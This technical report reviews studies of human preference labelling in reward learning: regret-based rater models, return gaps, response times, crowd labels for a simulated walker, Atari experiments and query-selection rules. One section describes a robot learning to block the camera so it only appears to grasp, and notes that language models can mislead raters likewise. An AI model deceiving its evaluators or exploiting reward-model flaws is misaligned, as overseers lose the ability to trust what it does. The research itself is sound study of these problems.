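The simplest example is a grid in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts that choices will split evenly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the second clip a regret of 4, counting the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip, which is surely closer to what people would do.

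In another of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. A second car avoids a crash but loses points for a scrape. The first car has the higher return, so a script that sums rewards would rank it higher.

The same thing can happen with the two walkers from the beginning of the report, one that gets up from the floor and one that stumbles while running. Suppose the first starts in a state from which the best policy could collect 900 points, earns 5 points while getting up, and ends in a state worth 890. Its regret is 900 − (5 + 890) = 5. The second starts in a state worth 950, earns 35 points, and ends off balance in a state worth 870, so its regret is 45. With a β of 10 in both formulas, summed reward predicts that 95% of raters will choose the stumbling runner, while regret predicts that 98% will choose the walker getting up. If raters choose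 by regret, scoring them by summed reward would mark nearly all of their choices as wrong.

To find out which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compare short routes in a delivery game on a grid. The agent gained 50 points for reaching its destination and one for each coin. It lost 50 for running into a sheep, two for each step on brick, one for each step on plain road, and one for each roadblock. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that matched human preferences better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports the same advantage for regret and for a closely related measure, the change in expected return.

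This is good evidence, from real people, that summed reward is a poor model of how people judge short clips. It is less certain how well this applies to walkers. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this will be less true where people have little expertise. Anybody can work out the best route on a small grid, but few people know the best way for a headless two-legged torso to recover its balance. They may instead judge how human the movement looks, which is neither return nor regret. Knox and colleagues also suspect that raters' training and the design of the labelling interface can influence whether people judge outcomes or decisions.

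The two formulas give the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task, and involve no randomness along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore compares whole trajectories, because its scripted raters would otherwise give labels that don't match human judgement. The drawback is that a single answer about a long run gives little indication of which steps led to it. Recent-policy queries usually show segments cut from the middle of runs, where one walker may be getting up while the other is already moving, so the two formulas can easily give different predictions.

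This changes which pairs count as hard. The two clips on the grid are easy to rank even though their returns are equal, and some recent pairs with nearly equal returns may be just as easy for a person. Asking several people about the same pair would help to separate random mistakes from a difference in standards. If raters are only making random mistakes, the majority should still favour the clip with the higher return, if only slightly. If four in five choose the clip with the lower return, they are probably applying a different standard.

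### Two experiments on the return gap

Mu and colleagues ran two experiments, one for each method, on how people's accuracy changes with the return gap. In both, the researchers labelled the clips themselves, and each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 50 steps.

| | S-EPOA | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cheetah running, walker running, quadruped walking, quadruped running | Robot arm turning a dial, robot arm hammering a nail, walker walking |
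| Return gaps | 500, 100 and 10 | 300, 100 and 10 for the arm; 30, 10 and 1 for the walker |
| Queries per gap | 60 | 20 in each of three runs |
| Measures | Match with the true reward | Share of pairs answered, and match with the true reward |

In the published version of *S-EPOA*, the labels match the true reward less often as the gap shrinks. The paper plots the rates as bars without giving numbers. In *CLARIFY*, where the raters could skip unclear pairs, they answered a smaller share of the pairs as the gap shrank, and their answers were less accurate.

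The gaps in the two experiments are on different scales. The simulator used for the cheetah, walker and quadruped tasks gives at most one point per step, so two 50-step clips can't differ by more than 50 points, and gaps of 100 and 500 must be differences between whole runs. A gap of 10 points is a fifth of the maximum for a clip but only 1% of the maximum for a run of 1,000 steps. The arm tasks give up to 10 points per step, so the *CLARIFY* gaps are 60%, 20% and 2% of the maximum clip return in all three tasks.

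The drop in accuracy among answered pairs is the most informative finding, because it counts against a simple threshold. A rater who skipped every pair that was too close and ranked the rest correctly would have perfect accuracy at every gap. The authors skipped more of the close pairs but also made more mistakes on those they answered. People's behaviour seems to combine the two models, in that they skip some pairs when they notice they are uncertain, but their remaining answers still get gradually worse as the gap shrinks. However, three gap sizes are too few to show the shape of the curve, and a threshold that varied from pair to pair would also produce a gradual decline.

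In another experiment in *CLARIFY*, raters labelled pairs of walker clips that an existing method had chosen by ensemble disagreement, in three runs of 100 labels each. They found 53% of the pairs clear enough to answer, and 67% of their answers matched the true reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater is right 67% of the time when the gap is about 0.7β. Pairs for which a reward model's predictions are uncertain can therefore be hard even for people who know the task well.

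The samples in the return-gap experiments are small. With 60 answers and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy can easily fall between 64% and 86%. Appendix C of *S-EPOA* does not specify whether each task had 60 queries per gap or all four tasks shared them. If they shared them, each bar is based on 15 answers and the uncertainty doubles. Skipped queries make the *CLARIFY* samples even smaller. It takes about 1,500 answers to distinguish a rater who is right 52.5% of the time from one who tosses a coin.

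The raters were also unusually well prepared, since they knew the tasks and their instructions followed the parts of the written reward. For the walking task in *CLARIFY*, they were told to choose the walker that stood more stably. If the two were equally stable, they were to choose the one that moved faster or more smoothly, and then the more upright one. These instructions probably reduced the errors that occur when raters judge by a different standard from the reward, so ordinary raters might match the reward less often.

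But the instructions could also create mismatches. The written reward combines posture and speed into one number, while the instructions tell raters to judge stability first and consider speed only to break a tie. A rater who followed them and picked a slightly steadier but much slower walker could contradict the reward without misjudging either walker.

The main limitation for recent-policy queries is the source of the clips. *CLARIFY* took them from a fixed dataset made from the replay buffers of earlier agents. The buffer held 100,000 steps for the walker, 350,000 for the dial and 500,000 for the hammer, so a pair could combine behaviour from very different stages of training. One clip might show the walker falling forwards and the other show it crouching, with nearly equal returns. Two recent clips with the same return gap might both show the same gait, and that pair would probably be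 harder to judge. It is unclear from the descriptions of the *S-EPOA* experiment which policies produced its clips.

Based on these experiments, people will probably label recent pairs less accurately than pairs with large return gaps, because recent pairs tend to have small gaps. But the experiments are not enough to predict how accurate the labels on recent pairs would be. Predicting that would require clips from one policy, with the return gap recorded for each pair, labelled by raters who had not designed the method.

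### Response time as a sign of difficulty

A rater's hesitation may indicate that a pair is close. According to the psychological research behind *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), people decide faster when their preference is stronger. For example, someone who dislikes a product skips past it quickly.

The usual explanation is a diffusion model of choice. The rater collects noisy evidence about which option is better, and the running total drifts up or down until it reaches one of two limits and triggers an answer. A larger difference between the options makes the total drift faster. In its simplest form, with a rater who is equally cautious on every query, the model gives the same accuracy formula as Bradley-Terry. It also gives the average decision time T:

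T(Δ) / T(0) = tanh(x) / x, with x = Δ / 2β

T(0) is the average time for two equally good options, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Suppose T(0) is two seconds. Raters then take about 0.7 seconds on average for a gap of 6β, 1.5 for 2β, 1.96 for 0.5β and 2.00 for 0.1β. So if the model is right, response time separates obvious pairs from close ones quite well. It is almost useless for telling a close pair (0.5β) from one too close to rank (0.1β), because the times differ by only 0.04 seconds. Late in training, when nearly every recent pair is close, response time would add little.

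Several methods use response times to learn from fewer comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines response times with choices in a way that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of how strong a preference is. It cites findings that they often correlate with the value differences a model learns from choices alone, but it also discusses complications in this relationship.

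None of this seems to have been tested on clips of a moving agent, where response times are harder to interpret than they are for products. In the 2017 experiments, people took three to five seconds per query and the robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, so watching took up much of the measured time. Replaying the clips once would add 1.5 seconds, far more than the differences the model predicts between close pairs. A bored rater may also give up on the hardest queries and so answer them fastest.

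## How raters' labels change as the agent improves

Unlike the experiments on the return gap, the study by Metcalf and colleagues followed an agent through training, so it can show how labels change as the agent learns. The agent was the walker used to introduce the training loop at the beginning of the report. A crowd labelled pairs of clips at ten points in training, and a script labelled pairs on the same schedule for comparison. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find the pairs harder to label as the walker improves, but some of their data fit that conclusion badly.

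### Ten rounds with a crowd

Metcalf and colleagues trained the walker to stand, walk and run, using the true reward, a scripted rater's labels and the crowd's labels separately. The first round of questions came at step 10,000 and the tenth at step 190,000. In each round the program selected 200 pairs by ensemble disagreement, and 50 people labelled each pair. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

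Raters chose from the same four answers as in the 2017 experiments, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers removed pairs labelled "cannot tell", which numbered at most 27 in a round. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to train the reward model.

The script recorded a tie only when two returns were exactly equal, which never happened in the first round. That round came before any training on the three tasks, so people and the script labelled the same 200 pairs for all three. In later rounds, they labelled different pairs.

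The table shows how often the crowd's first-round labels matched the script's, and how well the resulting policies did. A score of 0.80 means that, on average over the period, a policy earned 80% of what the policy trained on the true reward earned at the same point in training.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matching the script, round one | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after round one, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
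| Score after round one, script | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score up to step 190,000, people | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Score up to step 190,000, script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Score from step 190,000 to 500,000, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Score from step 190,000 to 500,000, script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, people's labels had produced better policies than the script's on all three tasks. This is surprising, since the script's labels always match the true return, but the result is fragile. The paper gives no spread for these scores. In a related test on the running task, it treats a difference of 0.07 as within one standard deviation, so the lead of 0.05 on that task means little. Even the policy trained on the true reward had received only 20,000 steps of training by then, and a score of 1.01 doesn't mean the walker could run. The lead also disappeared when scores were averaged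 over the whole labelling period, with people and the script within 0.02 of each other on every task.

The gap in the script's favour opened after step 190,000, when the questions stopped, and was largest for standing, the easiest task. The crowd-trained walkers' average score didn't fall on any task, although the paper calls the gap a drop in performance. Their standing score barely changed, and their walking and running scores improved less than with the script.

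Meanwhile, the raters increasingly agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa across the three tasks rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If there were only two possible answers, each equally common overall, a kappa of 0.1 would correspond to a split of about 66 to 34 on a typical pair, and 0.45 to about 84 to 16.

### Why the policies fell behind while agreement rose

Raters disagreed less as the walker improved, and ties became slightly rarer overall. If the clips had become hard to tell apart, raters should have disagreed more or called more ties. Metcalf and colleagues nevertheless infer that people could no longer guide the walker well once its behaviour resembled the target, though at one point they suggest that choosing became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better example.

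The results for walking and running give the paper's conclusion some support. In the last round of both tasks, ties were about as common as preferences for one clip. The rate at which raters' labels matched the script's also fell over the last two rounds for walking, but it rose slightly for standing and running. With about 200 pairs in a round, this rate has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so a fall over two rounds in one task out of three is weak evidence.

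Standing is the hardest case for the authors to explain. By the eighth round, raters agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs. Yet over the course of training, their labels matched the script less often on standing than on the other two tasks, and standing ended with the largest gap in performance. Raters who couldn't see a difference would not have agreed so strongly. It seems more likely that they saw one and judged it by a different standard from the written reward. For example, a walker that crouches steadily may appear to stand well but still lose points for height.

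The size of the crowd also makes random mistakes an unlikely explanation for most of the mismatches. If each of 50 raters independently had a 60% chance of matching the script's label, the majority would match it about 90% of the time. In the first round, the majority matched it on only 58% to 75% of pairs. Some of the mismatched pairs may have been so close that even a majority of 50 was little better than chance. Other mismatches must come from ties, because the script never labels a pair as a tie. If a fifth of the crowd's labels for walking were ties, the 75% match would mean that the crowd's labels matched the script's on 94% of the remaining pairs.

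Raters' standards depend partly on their instructions. For walking, Metcalf and colleagues reused the instructions from 2017, which put movement to the right first and height second. The crowd-trained "walker" learned to run, with both feet off the ground at once. Running alone need not have lowered its score, because the simulator's walking reward sets a minimum speed and no maximum. For their own running walker, Mu and colleagues told raters to put standing upright first and to compare speed only if both walkers were upright or neither was. If one walker dived forwards and another stood still, a careful rater would choose the diving walker under the 2017 instructions and the standing one under Mu and colleagues' instructions.

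The timing of the gap suggests that the lack of later labels was another cause. The policy trained for another 310,000 steps after the last labels, 62% of the run, so any lasting error in the reward model had all that time to influence it. The script's reward model was frozen too, and its standing walker still reached 0.96, so freezing can't be the whole explanation. But a long period without labels would do more damage to a reward model that had learned a slightly different goal. Continuing the crowd's questions to step 500,000 would help to separate the two causes. If the gap closed, the missing labels were largely responsible, and if it stayed, the different standard probably was.

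The rise in agreement may come mostly from easier pairs rather than from the raters. In the first round the buffer held 10,000 steps, or ten runs, which is also the number of runs QPA draws its pairs from. By the last round it held 190,000 steps. If the program had picked pairs at random, both clips would have come from the latest 20,000 steps only about 1% of the time. Selecting by ensemble disagreement changes that figure, but it doesn't favour recent clips. Many late pairs could therefore have compared a competent walker with a much earlier one lying on the floor, and people would agree about those.

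The first round is thus the only one that clearly resembles recent-policy queries, and people's agreement in that round was little above chance. The mix of old and new clips changed along with the walker, so we can't tell from the later rounds whether people get better or worse at comparing two recent clips. The results fit better with the crowd-trained policies falling behind because raters used a different standard, followed by a long period without correction, than because raters became less able to see differences between clips.

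### People against scripts in older experiments

Atari experiments from 2017 and 2018 support the idea that people's labels often do worse than a script's because people want something different from what the script rewards. In most of the games that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2017, people's labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. They list mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate labels on a few situations, as possible causes. In Q*bert, where a character changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them, short clips can be confusing, and the agent trained by people never got past the first level.

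People trained the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, better than the script did. They were instructed to prefer an ant that stood upright, and this preference helped it learn to move. People also did well in the driving game Enduro because they rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. An agent trained on the game's own score rarely overtook by accident, so it had little to learn from.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had contractors label clips from nine games. The contractors' labels were better than the script's only in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as good in most of the others.

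The researchers made the script give wrong answers at various rates to separate the effect of mistakes from that of different standards. At the contractors' mistake rate of 5 to 10%, the script's errors did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain little of the poor results in Pong and Breakout. In both games, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the reward model learned that dropping the ball could be worthwhile if an easy hit followed the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

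Raters also tried to encourage exploration by choosing clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but this tended to trap it in repetitive behaviour.

The 5 to 10% mistake rate is relevant to recent-policy queries because the program drew each batch of clips from the agent's recent behaviour. Contractors labelled a batch about every 12 rounds of a 500-round training run, so each batch came from roughly the latest 2% of training. The low rate is encouraging, but it covers the whole run, so it can't show whether mistakes became more common as the agent improved. Losing a life or hitting a ball is also easier to recognise than a slightly better stride. And the agents began by imitating an expert player, so raters didn't have to judge the erratic behaviour of an untrained policy.

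Both studies also found that stopping the labels early is risky, even when they come from a script that makes no mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the beginning of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents from scratch using frozen reward models from successful runs. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. During normal training, raters see such behaviour soon after it becomes common and can mark it down. This is a good reason to keep asking raters about recent behaviour, and it makes the long unlabelled stretch in the walker study more suspect.

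### Early training: behaviour nobody has a standard for

An untrained walker does nothing that resembles the task, so a rater has to decide which kind of failure is better. In the walker study, the crowd had only a weak preference for most of the first-round pairs. When people judged the same clips for walking and for running, they matched the script 75% of the time for walking and 58% for running, perhaps because nothing in the clips looked like running.

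The labels were still useful. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to call ties helped. When two walkers thrash on the floor, the script ranks one above the other even if their returns differ by a fraction of a point, and the reward model is trained to fit that ranking. A rater who answers "equal" trains the model to score them alike. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Letting the script call ties when returns are very close would show whether people's early advantage disappears. People may also have done better because they recognised useful attempts, such as a walker getting one leg under its body, as they did with the ant and in Enduro.

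The test described earlier for walking, which trained on the first-round pairs with the highest agreement, also covered standing and running. On standing, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave a score of 0.55, 100 random pairs gave 0.66, and the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave 0.44. On running, the scores were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.87, in the same order. Random pairs were clearly better than high-agreement pairs on walking and standing, and about as good on running. However, only 173 pairs were left after the "cannot tell" answers were removed, so 27 pairs were in both the highest and the lowest group. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so raters were fairly divided on most of the "high-agreement" pairs. The test is a reason not to discard contested pairs early in training, but it can't show whether discarding them would be wise later, when raters agree more.

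Researchers have several ways to avoid showing raters the worst early clips. According to *RIME* (2024), a random policy often produces pairs that teach the reward model very little, so the agent should first practise reaching as many different states as it can. The 9,000 exploration steps in the walker study serve this purpose. Ibarz and colleagues had the agent imitate an expert first; with preference labels alone, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge.

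Instructions can settle some odd cases for which raters would otherwise have to invent their own rules. In the 2017 Atari experiments, a clip might begin after the agent had already died. Christiano and colleagues told raters to treat such a clip as average play, but to call a clip definitely bad if it showed, or might have shown, even one frame of the death. Two clips taken moments apart from the same failed run could therefore receive quite different labels.

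Raters' standards can also change as the agent learns. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that the scores people give an agent depend on how well it currently behaves. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes how trainers typically praise a mediocre action early on because it is an improvement, then criticise the same action once the agent can do better. Scores can vary widely even within one session. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), where 50 people scored agents in real time, nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart received very different scores.

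Comparisons should suffer less from this, because a rater who becomes stricter about everything will lower their opinion of both clips equally and still make the same choice. But the choice can change if the rater's priorities do. Someone might choose the more upright walker while the agent is learning to stand, and the faster one a few rounds later. The old labels remain in the dataset, so the reward model has to fit them along with the new ones.

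### Late training: small differences between competent runs

Late in training, raters know what behaviour they are looking for, but two runs of the same policy may show it equally well. The ties in the last round of walking and running are one sign of this. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) reports another from simulated robot hands. Over successive rounds of training, the reward model fitted to people's labels gave increasingly neutral predictions about which of two trajectories people would prefer. However, the model's prediction can be neutral for a pair that a person would find easy to rank.

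*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training four-legged robots, has the best human data on small differences between competent runs. Five people each answered 105 queries about a simulated robot walking with its body at various heights and angles. They saw a reference video of the desired posture, with the body level and 45 cm high, and either chose which of two clips came closer to it or answered "can't decide".

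The researchers measured each clip's distance from the target and took the difference between the two distances. For two features the distance is

d = (height error / 40 cm + angle error / 20°) / √2

where 40 cm and 20° are the full ranges that the two features could cover. When the two clips were almost equally far from the target, people couldn't decide on about 60% of queries. When they did decide, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. They always decided once the difference exceeded 0.4, and were always right above 0.3. To reach 0.4, one robot could match the target exactly while the other stood 16 cm too high and leaned by 4 degrees.

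That is a large difference for two runs of one well-trained policy, so people would probably answer "can't decide" on many late recent-policy queries. But the answers they do give may be quite reliable if they know the standard precisely. The 2025 test made this unusually easy, because the target was on the screen and raters had to judge only two features. The robots also came from policies the researchers had trained separately to have different postures. Successive versions of one policy might differ in ways that are harder to describe.

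Kadokawa and colleagues then compared two ways of drawing pairs. The standard method showed two runs of a single policy, while DAPPER trained a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and paired its runs with those of a past policy. At the strictest of three thresholds, DAPPER learned the target posture within 2,000 queries and the standard method didn't. However, a simulated rater gave all the labels, and the five people only helped to set the thresholds below which it couldn't choose between runs. DAPPER also explored more varied behaviour and did better even when the simulated rater could rank every pair, so easier questions were only part of its advantage.

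No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested recency directly by having people label both recent-policy pairs and pairs of mixed age from the same agent, with everything else held constant. Researchers still collect human labels. *PAWS* (2026), for example, had ten people other than its authors each compare 50 pairs of robot-arm clips on each of two tasks. But the clips came from a fixed set of 100 segments per task, the study did not compare recent with older behaviour, and raters had to choose one clip even when the two looked the same.

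Such a comparison would also have to guard against raters guessing which clip is newer. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people watched demonstrations of an agent's policy before and after it learned from feedback and judged whether it had improved. By default they assumed that feedback always helps. Demonstrations that highlighted the most important differences made their judgements more accurate. A rater who assumes that feedback always helps could score well on pairs of mixed age by favouring whichever walker looks more practised, but would not have that clue when both clips are recent.

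### When training favours what the camera hides

Raters' labels can get worse during training even if the raters don't change, because the agent learns to produce behaviour that they misjudge. OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

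Early in training, a hand would end up in that position only occasionally and by accident, so a rater who took it for a grasp would mislabel only a few clips. The reward model would then score a false grasp about as highly as a real one, and training would push the policy towards whichever was easier. After enough training, nearly every clip could contain a false grasp, and a rater who was no worse at judging clips than before would mislabel almost all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about this problem, points out that the evaluators saw the hand from only one angle. Language models can mislead their raters in a similar way.

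Rater agreement and label accuracy on recent pairs might not reveal the problem. Raters who see the same camera angle may agree completely because they all miss the same thing. If both clips show a false grasp, their true returns are equal, so a tie is the accurate label even though the agent still can't pick anything up. Adding older clips from the same angle wouldn't help much either, because a real grasp from the replay buffer would look no better than a false one.

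OpenAI solved this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge how far the hand was from the object.

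## How the choice of pairs makes labelling easier or harder

The white lines made the same clips easier to judge. A program can also make judging easier without changing the clips, by choosing more carefully which ones to pair. Ten runs of 1,000 steps contain 200 separate clips of 50 steps, which can form 19,900 pairs, and raters will see a few hundred at most. Most selection rules don't depend on how hard a pair is for a person to judge.

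### How ensemble disagreement chooses pairs

The most common selection rule is ensemble disagreement, which works in four steps.

1. The program trains several reward models, usually three, on the same labels. The models start from different random settings, so they tend to agree about behaviour that the labels cover well and differ about the rest.
2. It draws a large pool of candidate pairs at random.
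3. For each pair, each model predicts the probability that a rater will choose the first clip.
4. The program calculates the variance of these predictions and shows the rater the pairs with the highest variance.

If the models predict 10%, 50% and 90%, either answer will count heavily against one of them, so the pair is worth asking about. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero and the program skips it.

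A related rule, entropy, averages the models' predictions and picks the pairs whose average is closest to 50%. It ranks these two pairs equally, because both average 50%. Feng and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs using two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has yet to learn, and more labels reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the rater's own answers, and it remains even when the model has learned the reward perfectly. Three models that all predict 50% may have correctly learned that the two clips are equally good, but the entropy rule would keep sending such pairs to the rater.

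The two rules perform about equally well with a scripted rater. But Feng and colleagues argue that entropy is unsuitable in practice because it tends to choose questions that burden people. Testing with a script that never makes mistakes can't reveal this problem.

### Why disagreement can favour close pairs

In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues argue that ensemble disagreement also tends to pick pairs that people can't tell apart, because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where two clips are equally good. Suppose three reward models misjudge how much better the first clip is than the second by −1, 0 and +1. If the true gap is 0, they predict a 27%, 50% and 73% chance that a rater prefers the first clip, a spread of 46 percentage points. If the true gap is 4, they predict 95%, 98% and 99%, a spread of 4 points. The models make the same errors about the gap in both pairs, but their predictions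 differ about 11 times as much on the close one.

Proposition 1 of the paper makes this argument general. It assumes that each model's estimate of a clip's return follows a normal distribution centred on the true return, with the same standard deviation c for every clip, and that the errors on the two clips are independent. The estimated gap then varies around the true gap Δ with a standard deviation of √2 × c. The variance of the predictions has no exact formula, but the proof uses the approximation

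variance ≈ p(1 − p)(1 − 1/t), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/t)) and t = √(1 + πc²/4)

Because c is the same for every pair, so is t, and only p changes. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, which happens when Δ is zero, and it shrinks as the gap in returns grows. Under these assumptions, disagreement is highest for clips with equal returns.

The assumption of equal noise often fails, because reward models make larger errors on behaviour unlike anything in their training data. If the errors on the pair with a gap of 4 were four times as large, the models would estimate gaps of 0, 4 and 8 and predict 50%, 98% and almost 100%. These predictions would span 50 percentage points, more than for the close pair. This could happen when a walker first gets to its feet, because the models have no labels for standing. They might then disagree most about a clip of it standing paired with a clip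 of it lying on the floor, even though anybody could rank the two.

The assumption of independent errors fails for clips that look alike. Each model receives nearly the same input for both clips, so it makes almost the same error on both, and the errors mostly cancel when it compares them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the estimated gap falls from 1.41c to 0.45c. For two copies of the same clip, it falls to zero and every model predicts 50%, so disagreement is at its lowest rather than at its highest, as the proposition implies.

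Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement should therefore favour clips with similar returns that differ in some way the networks can detect, such as the hopping and shuffling walkers described earlier. People might find some of these pairs easy to rank, but others might differ only in joint speeds that are hard to see in a video.

The scripted results in *CLARIFY* support the prediction about returns. The scripted rater skipped a pair if the two clips' returns differed by less than half the return of an average clip. It answered fewer of the pairs chosen by OPRL, a method that uses ensemble disagreement, than of those from a basic reward-learning method that apparently draws its pairs at random. When a robot arm had to turn a dial, it answered 32% of OPRL's pairs and 47% of the basic method's. The corresponding figures were 13% and 50% for hammering a nail, 26% and 37% for sweeping an object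 into a target area, and 16% and 36% for the walker. Disagreement therefore seems to select pairs with smaller return gaps than random selection would. But no person looked at these pairs, so the figures don't show how many of them a person would have found hard.

### Subtracting the rater's uncertainty

A program can instead estimate how sure the rater will be and avoid questions that the rater could only answer by guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, a correct answer to whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

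The standard method at the time, volume removal, chose such questions. It keeps many hypotheses about what the person wants and picks the query that should rule out the most. With two options, its score comes to

score = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the first option, averaged over the hypotheses. The score is highest when p is one half. Two copies of the same trajectory have a p of exactly one half, so they get the best possible score, although the answer would reveal nothing. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the method worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on some other pair first.

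Their alternative is to choose the query with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The second is how uncertain the rater would be, averaged over the hypotheses about what the rater wants.

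The table shows four queries. For each query, two equally likely reward models predict the probability that the rater will choose the first clip.

| Model A | Model B | Program's uncertainty | Rater's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

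The entropy rule gives the top three rows the same score. Information gain is highest for the first of these, where the models predict opposite answers but each predicts that the rater will be fairly sure. The question in the last row is just as easy for the rater, but the program can already predict the answer fairly well.

Ensemble disagreement would also rank the first query highest and give the last two a score of zero. But the two rules can score other queries differently. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same variance as predictions of 0.95 and 0.55, so these two queries get the same disagreement score. Their information gains are 0.12 and 0.17 bits, and the second is higher because one model's prediction, 0.95, is nearly certain.

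Bıyık and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users on four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. Information gain learned the users' preferences faster than volume removal on all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially early on, when mistakes can mislead the later choice of questions. They gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than with random questions.

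The study then tested the method with people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. They could also tell the two options apart more often, although this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. People on the simulated tasks then watched one trajectory optimised for each of the two learned rewards, and they tended to prefer the one from information gain.

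This is the best human evidence that a selection rule can make questions easier, because the participants were not the researchers and didn't know which method had chosen each question. But the study compared information gain with volume removal, which gives identical clips its highest score. Ensemble disagreement gives them its lowest score, so the result doesn't show that information gain produces easier questions than ensemble disagreement.

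The setting was also much simpler than training a walker. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features the researchers had defined, and the main simulations drew queries from 500,000 pairs of trajectories made with random actions. No agent was improving, so the candidates never became more alike.

Information gain also relies on a model of the rater. The simplest version uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that raters can easily see a large difference in reward. If the reward models had learned that touching the dial matters, the formula would rate the two robot arms at the dial as an easy pair, even though the contact is hard to see. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the rater.

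They also propose a rule for when to stop. The program stops once no available question has an information gain that outweighs the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes. They prove that this is the best moment to stop if the available questions stay the same. But an improving agent keeps producing new behaviour, so a program that stopped when all recent pairs looked uninformative might miss a valuable question 10,000 steps later. The experiments in which agents learned unwanted behaviour from frozen reward models are a reason to be careful with such a rule.

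### Finding clips that people can tell apart

Several newer methods look for distinguishable pairs more directly. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues have the agent learn a range of distinct behaviours, called skills, before any labelling. One skill might be crawling and another rolling over. Each skill has a code, z, and the policy chooses actions based on the state and the code. During this stage, the agent earns a reward for reaching states that are typical of its current skill but rare overall, which makes the skills more distinct.

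Once labelling begins, a small network estimates how much learned reward each skill's runs would collect. The program then gives every candidate pair a score:

score = (1 + difference between the two skills' estimated returns) × (1 + variance of the reward models' predictions)

Both quantities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the maximum variance but a difference of 0.1 scores 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. A pair with 0.6 for both scores 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, so the rule would choose the second pair. The estimated returns come from the learned reward, so the program can be wrong about which skills differ, particularly early in training.

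The scripted rater guessed when the returns of the two runs in a pair differed by less than 30% of the recent average. The table shows the share of pairs it could rank without guessing.

| Task | Disagreement | S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, run | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped, walk | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, run | 25% | 29% |

The new rule would raise label accuracy on the walker from about 62% to 73%, counting lucky guesses. On the running quadruped, accuracy would barely change, from 63% to 64%. Even with the new rule, the script had to guess on more than half of the pairs in every task.

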